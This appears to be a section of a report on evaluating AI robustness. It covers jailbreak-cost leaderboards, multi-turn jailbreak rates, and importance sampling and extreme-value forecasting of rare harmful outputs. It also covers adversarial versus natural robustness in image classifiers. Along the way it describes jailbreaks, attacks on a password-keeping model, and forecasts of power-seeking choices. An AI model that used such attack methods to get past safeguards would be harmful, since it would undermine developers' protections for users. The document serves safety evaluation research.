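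Measuring how much effort an attack takes can restore a ranking of models. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreak times for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The time also depended on the request, at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single score for a model could hide a large weakness.

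Davies also compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with their scores on capability tests. The correlation was weak, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Buyers therefore can't assume that the model that does their work best will also be the hardest to attack. This is one of the stronger practical arguments for adversarial testing, although capability scores don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary tasks.

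*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to jailbreak leading AI models. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models, looking for a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It estimated that an attacker using its tools could find one for Grok 4.5 for $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

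These prices rank the two weaker models and separate them from the stronger pair, but they don't show which of the stronger two is safer. They are also based on an attacker who makes little effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. In FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), failing a minimum standard based on common attacks means that attackers can readily jailbreak the model, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is secure.

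The number of attempts also matters. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at baseline and in 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns of conversation. Even if each attempt had only an independent 4.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 16 attempts. A single-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do, unless something limits how often they can try.

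Developers' own reports also describe progress. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company, so a test of this kind can still distinguish between models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anyone can query the model, though, and evidence about the attacks tried so far doesn't bound the success rate of attacks devised later.

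Even an accurate ranking of how hard models are to break won't directly predict which will have the most incidents, because attackers also choose their targets. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, someone refused by one model is likely to try several others. A model might then face more attacks because its rivals improved, even if its own safeguards stayed the same. Brown and Cox also describe attackers who, unsure what will work, attempt whatever the defender has rated most likely to succeed. If attackers used a public leaderboard this way, the lowest-ranked model could have the most incidents partly because of its ranking.

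## The case for searching out rare conditions and weighting them by frequency

A random sample of ordinary use gives a failure rate but seldom contains the rarest failures, and searching for those failures doesn't show how common they are. Some researchers think testers can find rare failures and still estimate the failure rate if they search for the conditions that break a system, test it heavily in those conditions, and then weight each failure by how often its conditions arise in real use. Researchers have tried this on automated cars and, more recently, on language models.

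### How the weighting works

Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Let p(x) be the share of real use in which condition x arises, and let f(x) be the chance that the system fails in that condition. The failure rate in real use is then a sum over all conditions:

failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

A tester who draws conditions at random from real use can estimate this sum directly, but will spend nearly every test on conditions the system handles well. Suppose the tester instead draws from a different mix, q(x), in which dangerous conditions are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

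failure rate = Σ q(x) × [f(x) × p(x)/q(x)]

The tester draws tests from q, scores each one 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplies the score by the weight p(x)/q(x), and averages the results over all the tests, including those without failures.

As an example, suppose one trip in 10,000 meets a mattress lying in the road, and an automated car fails on 20% of those trips and on no others. A tester runs 1,000 simulated trips and puts a mattress in half of them:

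| | Share of real trips (p) | Share of tests (q) | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress in the road | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| No mattress | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 |

The car fails in about 100 of the 500 trips with a mattress. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, so together they add up to 0.02. Dividing by the 1,000 tests gives 0.00002, or 2 failures per 100,000 trips, which is the true rate. Without the weights, the tester would have reported that the car fails on 10% of trips, 5,000 times the true rate.

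The standard error of this estimate is about 10% of its value. Achieving the same precision would take about 5.6 million ordinary trips, and 1,000 ordinary trips would most likely include no failures.

But the method works this well only if the tester has identified the conditions that cause the failures. Suppose the car also fails on 2 in 100,000 trips without a mattress, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is now 4 per 100,000. The 500 tests without a mattress have only a 1% chance of including one of these failures, so the estimate will usually stay near 2. If one turns up, its weight of nearly 2 will push the estimate to about 202. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs the tests only once.

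### Adversarial traffic for automated cars

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues applied importance sampling to simulated highway driving. To estimate p, they selected highway driving in daylight on dry roads from University of Michigan recordings of real driving, and sorted it into six situations, such as following another car or cutting in. For each combination of speeds and distances, they counted how often drivers changed lanes or accelerated or braked by a given amount. They then had the simulated cars make these moves at random with the same frequencies. The resulting speeds and gaps between cars were very similar to those in the recordings.

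To get q, the researchers made the surrounding traffic more dangerous, but only at selected moments and one car at a time. Every second, their program scored each possible move by each nearby car by multiplying how often real drivers make that move by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. They treated the tested car's software as unknown, so they used standard models of driving behaviour in its place to estimate that chance.

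The car with the highest total score became the adversary. It drew some moves from the ordinary frequencies and the rest in proportion to the scores, which favour dangerous moves. Anything the simulated drivers might ordinarily do therefore remained possible, which kept the weighted estimate unbiased even where the stand-in predicted the tested car's behaviour badly. But a bad stand-in would make the test less efficient.

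Feng and colleagues altered fewer than 2% of the moves made near the tested car, because the weight for a whole test is the product of the weights for every altered move. If 20 moves were each twice as likely in the test as in real traffic, the test's weight would be about one in a million. With many altered moves, a few tests could dominate the average. Altering one car at a time is reasonable because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

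The researchers tested two driving models. In the adversarial traffic, the second model crashed about once every 5 miles. After weighting, the estimate was one crash every 1.54 million miles, which matched the result from simulated ordinary traffic. The first model crashed about once every 513,000 miles, or about three times as often. Yet the second model kept smaller gaps and came closer to collisions in ordinary traffic, so ranking the two by how cautiously they drove would have wrongly favored the first.

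Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide how often the adversary should make a dangerous move. They rewarded the network for making the crash estimate more precise and discarded the moments when no crash was near, which were more than 99% of the training data. Another version, which collected its training data using the network's own latest choices, caused more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate, so a test that produces more failures can give a worse forecast.

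They also tested a real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, on two physical test tracks. The car drove on real roads while a simulator supplied virtual traffic for it to react to. The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| What was tested | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driving model, highway simulation (2021) | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
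| Second driving model, highway simulation (2021) | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |
| Two-lane highway simulation (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Roundabout simulation (2023) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

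In the highway simulation, the weighted results also matched ordinary traffic in the types of crash and the difference in speed at collision. One set of tests can therefore help predict the rate, type and severity of incidents.

However, the ordinary traffic in these comparisons was itself simulated. Weighting recovered the simulation's crash rate with far less testing than brute force, but neither study compared its estimates with the later crash records of cars in service, so the experiments don't show that a real road has the same crash rate. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road but left out conditions such as weather. The 2021 study also didn't test whether a car could recognise what was around it. A car could do well in both studies and still fail as Waymo's did, by driving through the cones at a closed ramp.

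### Rare responses from language models

For a language model, p depends on how often users send each prompt and how likely the model is to give each response to it. The model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it might write next, so testers who can run the model and see these probabilities can calculate exactly how likely any response to a given prompt is. They can therefore weight rare responses to that prompt without records of past use.

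Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this approach on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it further to write secure code, including password comparisons whose running time reveals nothing about the passwords. The trained model still occasionally wrote an insecure comparison, but so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically produced none. They therefore reversed the training's effect on the model's word probabilities and kept going in that direction until failures became common. In one batch, 124 of the altered model's 1,024 responses were insecure.

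They then estimated the trained model's failure rate in two ways. First, they weighted each failure by p/q. Second, they used the same failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate fell as the altered model moved back towards the trained one, and extended that trend. In 37 of 41 test cases, the trend estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by brute force, including some rates below 1 in 10,000.

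Weighting worked well for short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way, but its estimates were sometimes far off for longer ones. In one case the true rate was about 12 in 100,000, and the weighted estimate was 77 times too low. The altered model had failed often, but never by writing any of the faulty programs that the trained model wrote. The calculated margin of error reflected only the failures in the batch, so it was narrow and a tester would have had no warning. In another case, a single rare failure made the estimate 11 times too high. The trend method was more reliable in these cases, though one of its estimates was about eight times too low.

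Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched for rare inputs instead of rare responses. They used very small language models and artificial kinds of text, so they knew exactly how likely each input was. Their target outputs occurred between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internal calculations, and both did better than random sampling. But if the search can't find an input that causes the failure, importance sampling will probably estimate the failure's probability as zero, as it would for a model that never fails.

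Several methods from 2026 aim to reduce the computing the search requires or make it more complete. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards unsafe responses by changing its internal activity, then chooses the altered version expected to give the most stable weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model. They start many responses and periodically move computing effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure. All of these methods are difficult to check because finding the true rate of a very rare failure requires a huge number of responses, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. They are therefore hardest to check on the rarest failures, for which developers would most need them.

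### Forecasting from near misses

Importance sampling also requires testers to make a system fail many times. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method avoids this danger because it can extrapolate from queries that only come close to causing a failure.

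Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of producing a given behaviour its elicitation probability. The most direct way to measure it is to collect many responses to the same query and count how many show the behaviour. It takes less computation to calculate the chance that the model will write one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it. Jones and colleagues mostly used this second method, although it misses responses that give the same information in other words.

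To extrapolate, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. The researchers assume the pattern called Gumbel. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for the riskiest queries

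log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 1-in-10⁶ chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line predicts that it will fall by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The riskiest 0.01% would then have at least a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest 0.001% at least a 1-in-60 chance. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore be enough to predict a query that fails about once in 60 tries, even if the riskiest query tested failed only about once in 10,000.

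Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores.

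The method did better in two other experiments. In a smaller one that sampled full responses, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In the other, the researchers gave a model many sets of instructions and forecast its highest chance of choosing a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, such questions might not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

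A service that handles billions of queries would need the line to stay straight far beyond the 1,000-fold range that the researchers checked.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real people's prompts that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a further 2,050 prompts.

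One likely reason is that some kinds of dangerous prompt are too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that this biases the forecast downwards, because the line describes only the kinds of prompt the testers saw. In an artificial game, they told a model to keep a password secret and attacked it with several kinds of prompt. When the test included only the mildest kind, the forecast's squared error rose from about 3 to about 14.

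They propose training models so that their rare failures become easier to predict. This training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the toxic prompts. But they tested models much smaller than the leading ones, and caution that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk. Developers may prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes comparing methods with a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

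### Where the frequencies come from

A weighted failure rate is only as accurate as its estimate of p. If mattresses lay in the road on one trip in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimate in the earlier example would be ten times too low, and running more tests would not correct it. The same mistake could reverse the ranking of two cars if one handles mattresses better and the other handles floods better.

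Developers can often estimate p for ordinary use from recent records. Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations and found that, for one model, changes in what users sent would not by themselves have thrown any of their forecasts off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Records are less useful for very rare conditions, since even a large collection may not include them.

Conditions missing from the records also tend to be missing from the test. In the 2021 driving study, a move that no recorded driver had made in a given situation had a probability of zero, so the adversary never made it. Testers can invent such conditions and see whether the system fails, which may reveal a new kind of incident. But they would have to guess how often the conditions arise to include those failures in a rate.

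Deliberate attacks are even harder to weight by frequency, because attackers may switch to whatever works. If an exploit that appeared in one in a million past requests spread to one in 1,000, it would cause 1,000 times as many failures as the weighted estimate implied, even though the system hadn't changed.

Testers can still calculate a rate for each of several assumed numbers of attacks, but they can't use weighting to determine which number to expect. For instance, Waymo couldn't have used records of ordinary roadworks to predict how often its cars in Denver would meet the man with the cones.

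## Whether the two kinds of robustness go together in image recognition

If the models that best resist attack also made the fewest mistakes in ordinary use, either an ordinary or an adversarial test would rank models correctly, and testers would hardly need to choose between them. Image recognition is a good place to check whether they do, because researchers have run both kinds of test on the same models, sometimes on hundreds at a time.

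Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. They usually measure resistance to attack by applying small perturbations to the images, although few real attackers limit themselves to these. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes perturbations that fool the current model at each training step, then trains it to classify the altered images correctly. Researchers measure ordinary robustness using natural distribution shifts, which are differences between the training data and the data met in use that arise without deliberate modification, such as when photographs of the same objects come from a different source.

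### Photographs that defeat classifiers

The dragonfly pictures described earlier come from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues built it by applying the same ResNet-50 filter to 200 ImageNet categories. They left out easily confused categories, such as similar breeds of terrier, so that most errors would be as blatant as calling a Persian cat a candle.

DenseNet-121 got only about 2% of the ImageNet-A photographs right, even though it was not used to filter them. Classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet photographs of the same categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right on ImageNet-A.

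DenseNet-121's low score means that it shares weaknesses with ResNet-50. If their mistakes were unrelated, DenseNet-121 would have recognised most of the pictures. Both models were trained on the same photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues observed that classifiers rely too heavily on colour, texture and background. For instance, classifiers associate feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and they labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. One model's failures can therefore help predict what kind of failure another will have.

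However, the way the researchers selected the pictures distorts comparisons between models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots models' scores on ImageNet-A against their ordinary accuracy and shows a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5%, the result of random guessing. Above ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The test therefore can't rank the weaker models, and it exaggerates the differences among the stronger ones.

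Backgrounds explain part of the difficulty of ImageNet-A. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noted in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that many of its objects are small, surrounded by clutter or in unusual places, such as a stingray on a shore. They had volunteers crop each photograph to the labelled object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25%. Cropping also enlarges the object, so they repeated the test with the cropped objects at roughly their original size. Accuracy was then 17%, which suggests that about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background.

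The filter had kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so almost any change to them might have raised its score. But EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier that wasn't used in the filtering, also improved, from 38% to 49%. The volunteers discarded 127 photographs that showed objects from several categories or that they couldn't match to the label, including an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it. These flaws are too few to explain the low scores. On a smaller set with less background, two trained people scored 80% and 77% on a sample of the pictures, while the best classifier scored 50% on the full set.

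Later models do much better on ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues mention one that had already reached 84% with a huge amount of extra training data. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's model of that name, which averages 86.6% over six ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-A. Many of the photographs were therefore hard mainly for the classifiers of their time. A developer who used the 2% score to forecast a later system's error rate would have been far too pessimistic.

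### 204 models and seven natural shifts

ImageNet-A is only one of the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The collection included 78 standard models, 86 with some feature meant to make them more robust, such as adversarial training, and others that had learned from far more data. Many of the conditions were synthetic, which means that the testers altered existing images, for example by adding noise, blur, artificial fog or adversarial perturbations. Seven natural shifts used only unmodified images:

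- ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test.
- ObjectNet, which shows household objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds.
- Two sets of single frames from videos.
- Two sets that use the same videos but score each model on the worst frame near the original one.
- ImageNet-A.

A more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too, even if nobody has done anything to make it robust. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5.

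They therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that a standard model with the same acc₁ would typically have. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the standard models' results. If this line predicts 67% for the first model in the example and 79% for the second, the first has 8 points of effective robustness and the second has −3.

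The second model is still the better choice for reducing errors, because it makes 24 per 100 shifted images instead of 25. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method improves shifted accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. But a method could raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies the method to a given model.

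Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new datasets very well. It explained nearly all the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 83% on the other set. The models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so the ranking of two similar models would be less certain. Scores also fell on the new data. Even a leading model that did better than the fitted line predicted lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. An ordinary test could therefore rank models well but underestimate how often they would fail.

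Synthetic tests were much poorer predictors of effective robustness. Among nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlation with robustness to adversarial perturbations was −0.05. How well a model resisted these perturbations was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would do better on ImageNetV2 than its ordinary accuracy implied.

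Few models had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little for any test to predict. Taori and colleagues also found that some synthetic tests, such as those for blur or changes in brightness, were better predictors of robustness to new datasets than others. But models trained on blurred or brightened images did not become much more robust to new datasets.

The main exception involved video. Neighbouring frames look almost identical to a person, but a classifier may recognise an object in one and miss it in the next. When Taori and colleagues scored each model on the nearby frame it handled worst, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because the test resembles the attacks these models had trained on. Both use small changes selected to cause errors, although the changes in the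 test come from real footage.

But adversarial training had also reduced the models' ordinary accuracy, so they still made more mistakes on the worst frames even though they lost less accuracy when the frame changed. Among models based on ResNet-50, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the models they came from in the first collection, and 0.7 points less accurate in the second.

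Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Later work suggests that other changes to training may help too. Bolya and colleagues kept the training images fixed and changed the method, without using adversarial training. Finishing training on higher-resolution images, for example, added 0.5 points on the standard ImageNet test but 1.4 points to the six-test average. They did not calculate effective robustness, though, and part of the difference may have come from ImageNet-A, one of the six tests, where small gains in ordinary accuracy can produce large gains in score.

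### What an attack can reveal about noise

The results on new photographs suggest that attacks and ordinary errors are mostly unrelated. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for random noise. They consider Gaussian noise, which changes every number in an image by a random amount, typically about σ, the standard deviation.

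The link is exact for a linear classifier. Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the image, and a linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary. If a correctly classified image is a distance d from the boundary, the smallest perturbation an attacker can use to cause an error has size d.

Noise moves the image in a random direction, but only the part of the movement that points straight at the boundary matters. This part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The noise causes an error whenever this part is larger than d, so

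error rate in noise = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Rearranging gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate in noise)

If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, and the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The small images in CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, consist of 3,072 numbers each, so noise of this size typically moves them by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The attacker needs to move them less than a twentieth as far because the whole change goes in the most damaging direction.

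For a linear model and this kind of noise, a tester could use the same formula to predict error rates, as well as a ranking, from the results of an adversarial attack. If the smallest successful perturbation were 0.30 instead of 0.23, the error rate at the same noise level would be about 0.13%, roughly a seventh as high.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear formula held for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the nearest error they could find was at about the distance the formula predicted. This limits Scher and Trügler's objection that the nearest error may lie in a direction noise rarely takes. That can happen when the boundary curves, but the boundaries Ford and colleagues examined were usually close enough to flat for the formula to work.

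They also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If a model misclassifies a given share of noisy versions of an image, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. If σ is 0.1 and a developer wants at least half the noisy images to be 0.5 or more away from any error, the model can misclassify at most about 3 noisy images in 10 million. A model can therefore strongly resist perturbations of noisy images only if its errors in noise are extremely rare.

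The experiments supported this. Adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and training on noisy images made models somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that later failed against attacks hadn't improved accuracy in noise either, so a noise test could have revealed their weakness. One exception was an adversarially trained model that recognised handwritten digits. It resisted small perturbations better but didn't improve in noise, because its boundary wasn't close to flat.

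Even so, a low error rate on noisy images is weak evidence of accuracy under other changes, including some that look trivial. One ImageNet model that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on photographs with heavy noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% on a published version of the noisy photographs saved as compressed JPEG files. Nobody designed the compression to fool the model, and a person can barely see the difference.

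### Better defences and unfamiliar places

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides more evidence that the two kinds of robustness can rise together. It ranks defended models by robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under a fixed set of four attacks, which search for perturbations that cause errors. Among CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on three kinds of shifted data: corrupted images, new photographs resembling the originals, and photographs from another source.

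But higher robust accuracy often came with higher accuracy on ordinary images, which could by itself explain the better results on shifted data. Unlike effective robustness, Croce and colleagues' comparison doesn't correct for this, and they say their conclusions broadly agree with those of Taori and colleagues. The correlation is useful for choosing between two defended models, but it is a weaker guide to whether to use a defended model at all, because every highly robust model in Croce and colleagues' collection was noticeably less accurate on ordinary images than models with standard training.

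Adversarial scores must also be accurate to predict anything. One defence had a robust accuracy of 52.4% according to its developers, but 18.5% under Croce and colleagues' standard attacks and 7.4% when they restarted one of the attacks 30 times.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, compared models with and without adversarial training on kinds of images they had not seen before. They used four collections, each divided into several domains, such as photographs and sketches, or cameras at different locations. They trained on all but one of the domains and tested on the one left out. The table shows accuracy without adversarial training, then with it:

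| Collection | Familiar domains | Unfamiliar domain | Unfamiliar domain, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.7% → 92.8% | 80.2% → 75.3% | 0.3% → 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 77.1% → 72.0% | 58.9% → 52.2% | 0% → 34.0% |
| VLCS | 84.3% → 79.7% | 74.6% → 69.2% | 0% → 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 86.7% → 71.6% | 44.1% → 27.5% | 0% → 4.0% |

Resistance to attack carried over to the unfamiliar domains, though only slightly in TerraIncognita. Accuracy on unattacked images fell in every case, so a buyer who chose between these models by their scores under attack would have picked the one that was less accurate without an attack. The drop was larger in the unfamiliar domain than in the familiar ones, although the difference was less than two points for three of the four collections.

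### Why a defended model may rely on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) offer an explanation for losses of this kind in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They argue that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious cues, which accompany the right answer in the training data without determining it. Water behind a duck is a spurious cue, because a duck on grass is still a duck, whereas the bird's shape is a core feature.

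To see why, suppose a simplified model's output is a weighted sum of one core feature and one spurious cue, which always have the same value in the training data. The model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature and ignore the cue, or put a weight of ½ on each. Both versions produce the same output on unaltered training images.

Now let an attacker change the features by a total distance of ε. Against the first version, the attacker puts the whole change into the core feature and shifts the output by ε. Against the second, the best attack divides the change between the two features and shifts the output by

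ε × √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71ε

The second version is harder to attack, so adversarial training favours it. But when a picture shows a duck on grass, half of the evidence this version uses supports the wrong answer.

The result depends on how the test limits the attacker. Many tests cap the change to each feature separately rather than the total distance. The attacker can then change both features by ε, which shifts the output by ½ε + ½ε = ε, so the second version is no safer than the first. Moayeri and colleagues show that the cue helps here only if it varies on a larger scale than the core feature, because changes that spoil the core feature are then too small to disguise the cue.

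They tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models, ten trained against attackers with a cap on total distance and ten against attackers with separate caps. One experiment used Waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which 95% of the training pictures show water birds over water or land birds over land. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each model on these pictures, then measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds didn't match the birds. Accuracy fell more than it did for standard models in all ten models trained with the cap on total distance and in six of the ten trained with separate caps. This matches the theory, in which a cap on total distance has the stronger effect.

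The same models also lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their ordinary scores would explain, but not on a set of noisy and blurred images that kept the usual backgrounds. ObjectNet also varies the angle of the object, so this result alone wouldn't prove that backgrounds were responsible, but the experiments with artificial backgrounds make that explanation much more likely.

Moayeri and colleagues then trained new models on CIFAR-10 images with a slight colour tint that usually indicated the right group of categories. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the models were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A model's adversarial score can therefore rise because the model has learned a cue that would mislead it on other images.

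Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed a simplified version in which they trained one classifier, used it to compute perturbations, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. When the cue was only moderately reliable, perturbations with separate caps could make the second classifier depend on it less. This could happen even with a highly reliable cue if the core feature was easier to learn. They confirmed this only on artificial data, so it is unclear how often real photographs meet these conditions.

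### How the type of change affects the result

Most of these findings are compatible once the changes to the images are separated by type:

| What is different about the images | Result of adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Random noise in every pixel | Fewer errors, in most of the models Ford and colleagues tested |
| Severe loss of contrast | 55% accuracy instead of 85%, according to Ford and colleagues |
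| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects | Accuracy 5.7 points higher for one model that Taori and colleagues tested |
| Hard photographs from ImageNet-A | 45% accuracy instead of 38% for EfficientNet-B7, in figures from Li and colleagues |
| Backgrounds from other categories | A relative loss of 18.9% instead of 9.7% for one model that Moayeri and colleagues tested |

Noise, like an adversarial perturbation, changes many pixels slightly without changing the object or scene. A model that has learned to ignore small changes to pixels should cope better with both. A new background can leave every pixel of the object unchanged, so training to ignore small changes offers no obvious protection and may do harm. Low contrast could also be difficult for such a model because it shrinks the differences between pixels, and the model may ignore differences it needs.

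The results for renditions and ImageNet-A are less clear. The model that did better on renditions also had a modified design, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement. The ImageNet-A result comes from a method that trains on adversarial images alongside ordinary ones rather than in place of them. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried more conventional adversarial training on ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, but both scores are too close to zero for the difference to mean much.

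A developer who expects noisy cameras could therefore learn something from an adversarial test. But if the system needs to work in new places, testing it on photographs from those places would be more useful, because neither a perturbation score nor a noise score would show how much it depends on the background.

### Models that combine images and text

Most of the models in these studies can only sort images into a fixed list of categories. Newer vision-language models learn from images paired with text. CLIP, one of the best known, can classify an image by choosing the description that fits it best, and developers also use it to process images in larger systems that answer questions about them.

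Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models, including versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further to resist perturbations. These versions scored lower than standard CLIP on both ImageNet-A (34%) and 1,000 real photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached (32%).

Sticking the wrong word on an object is a deliberate attack that needs no computer. Training CLIP against computed perturbations failed to protect it from this much simpler attack and seems to have made it more vulnerable. In this case, a good score against perturbations was a poor guide to both natural failures and other adversarial ones.

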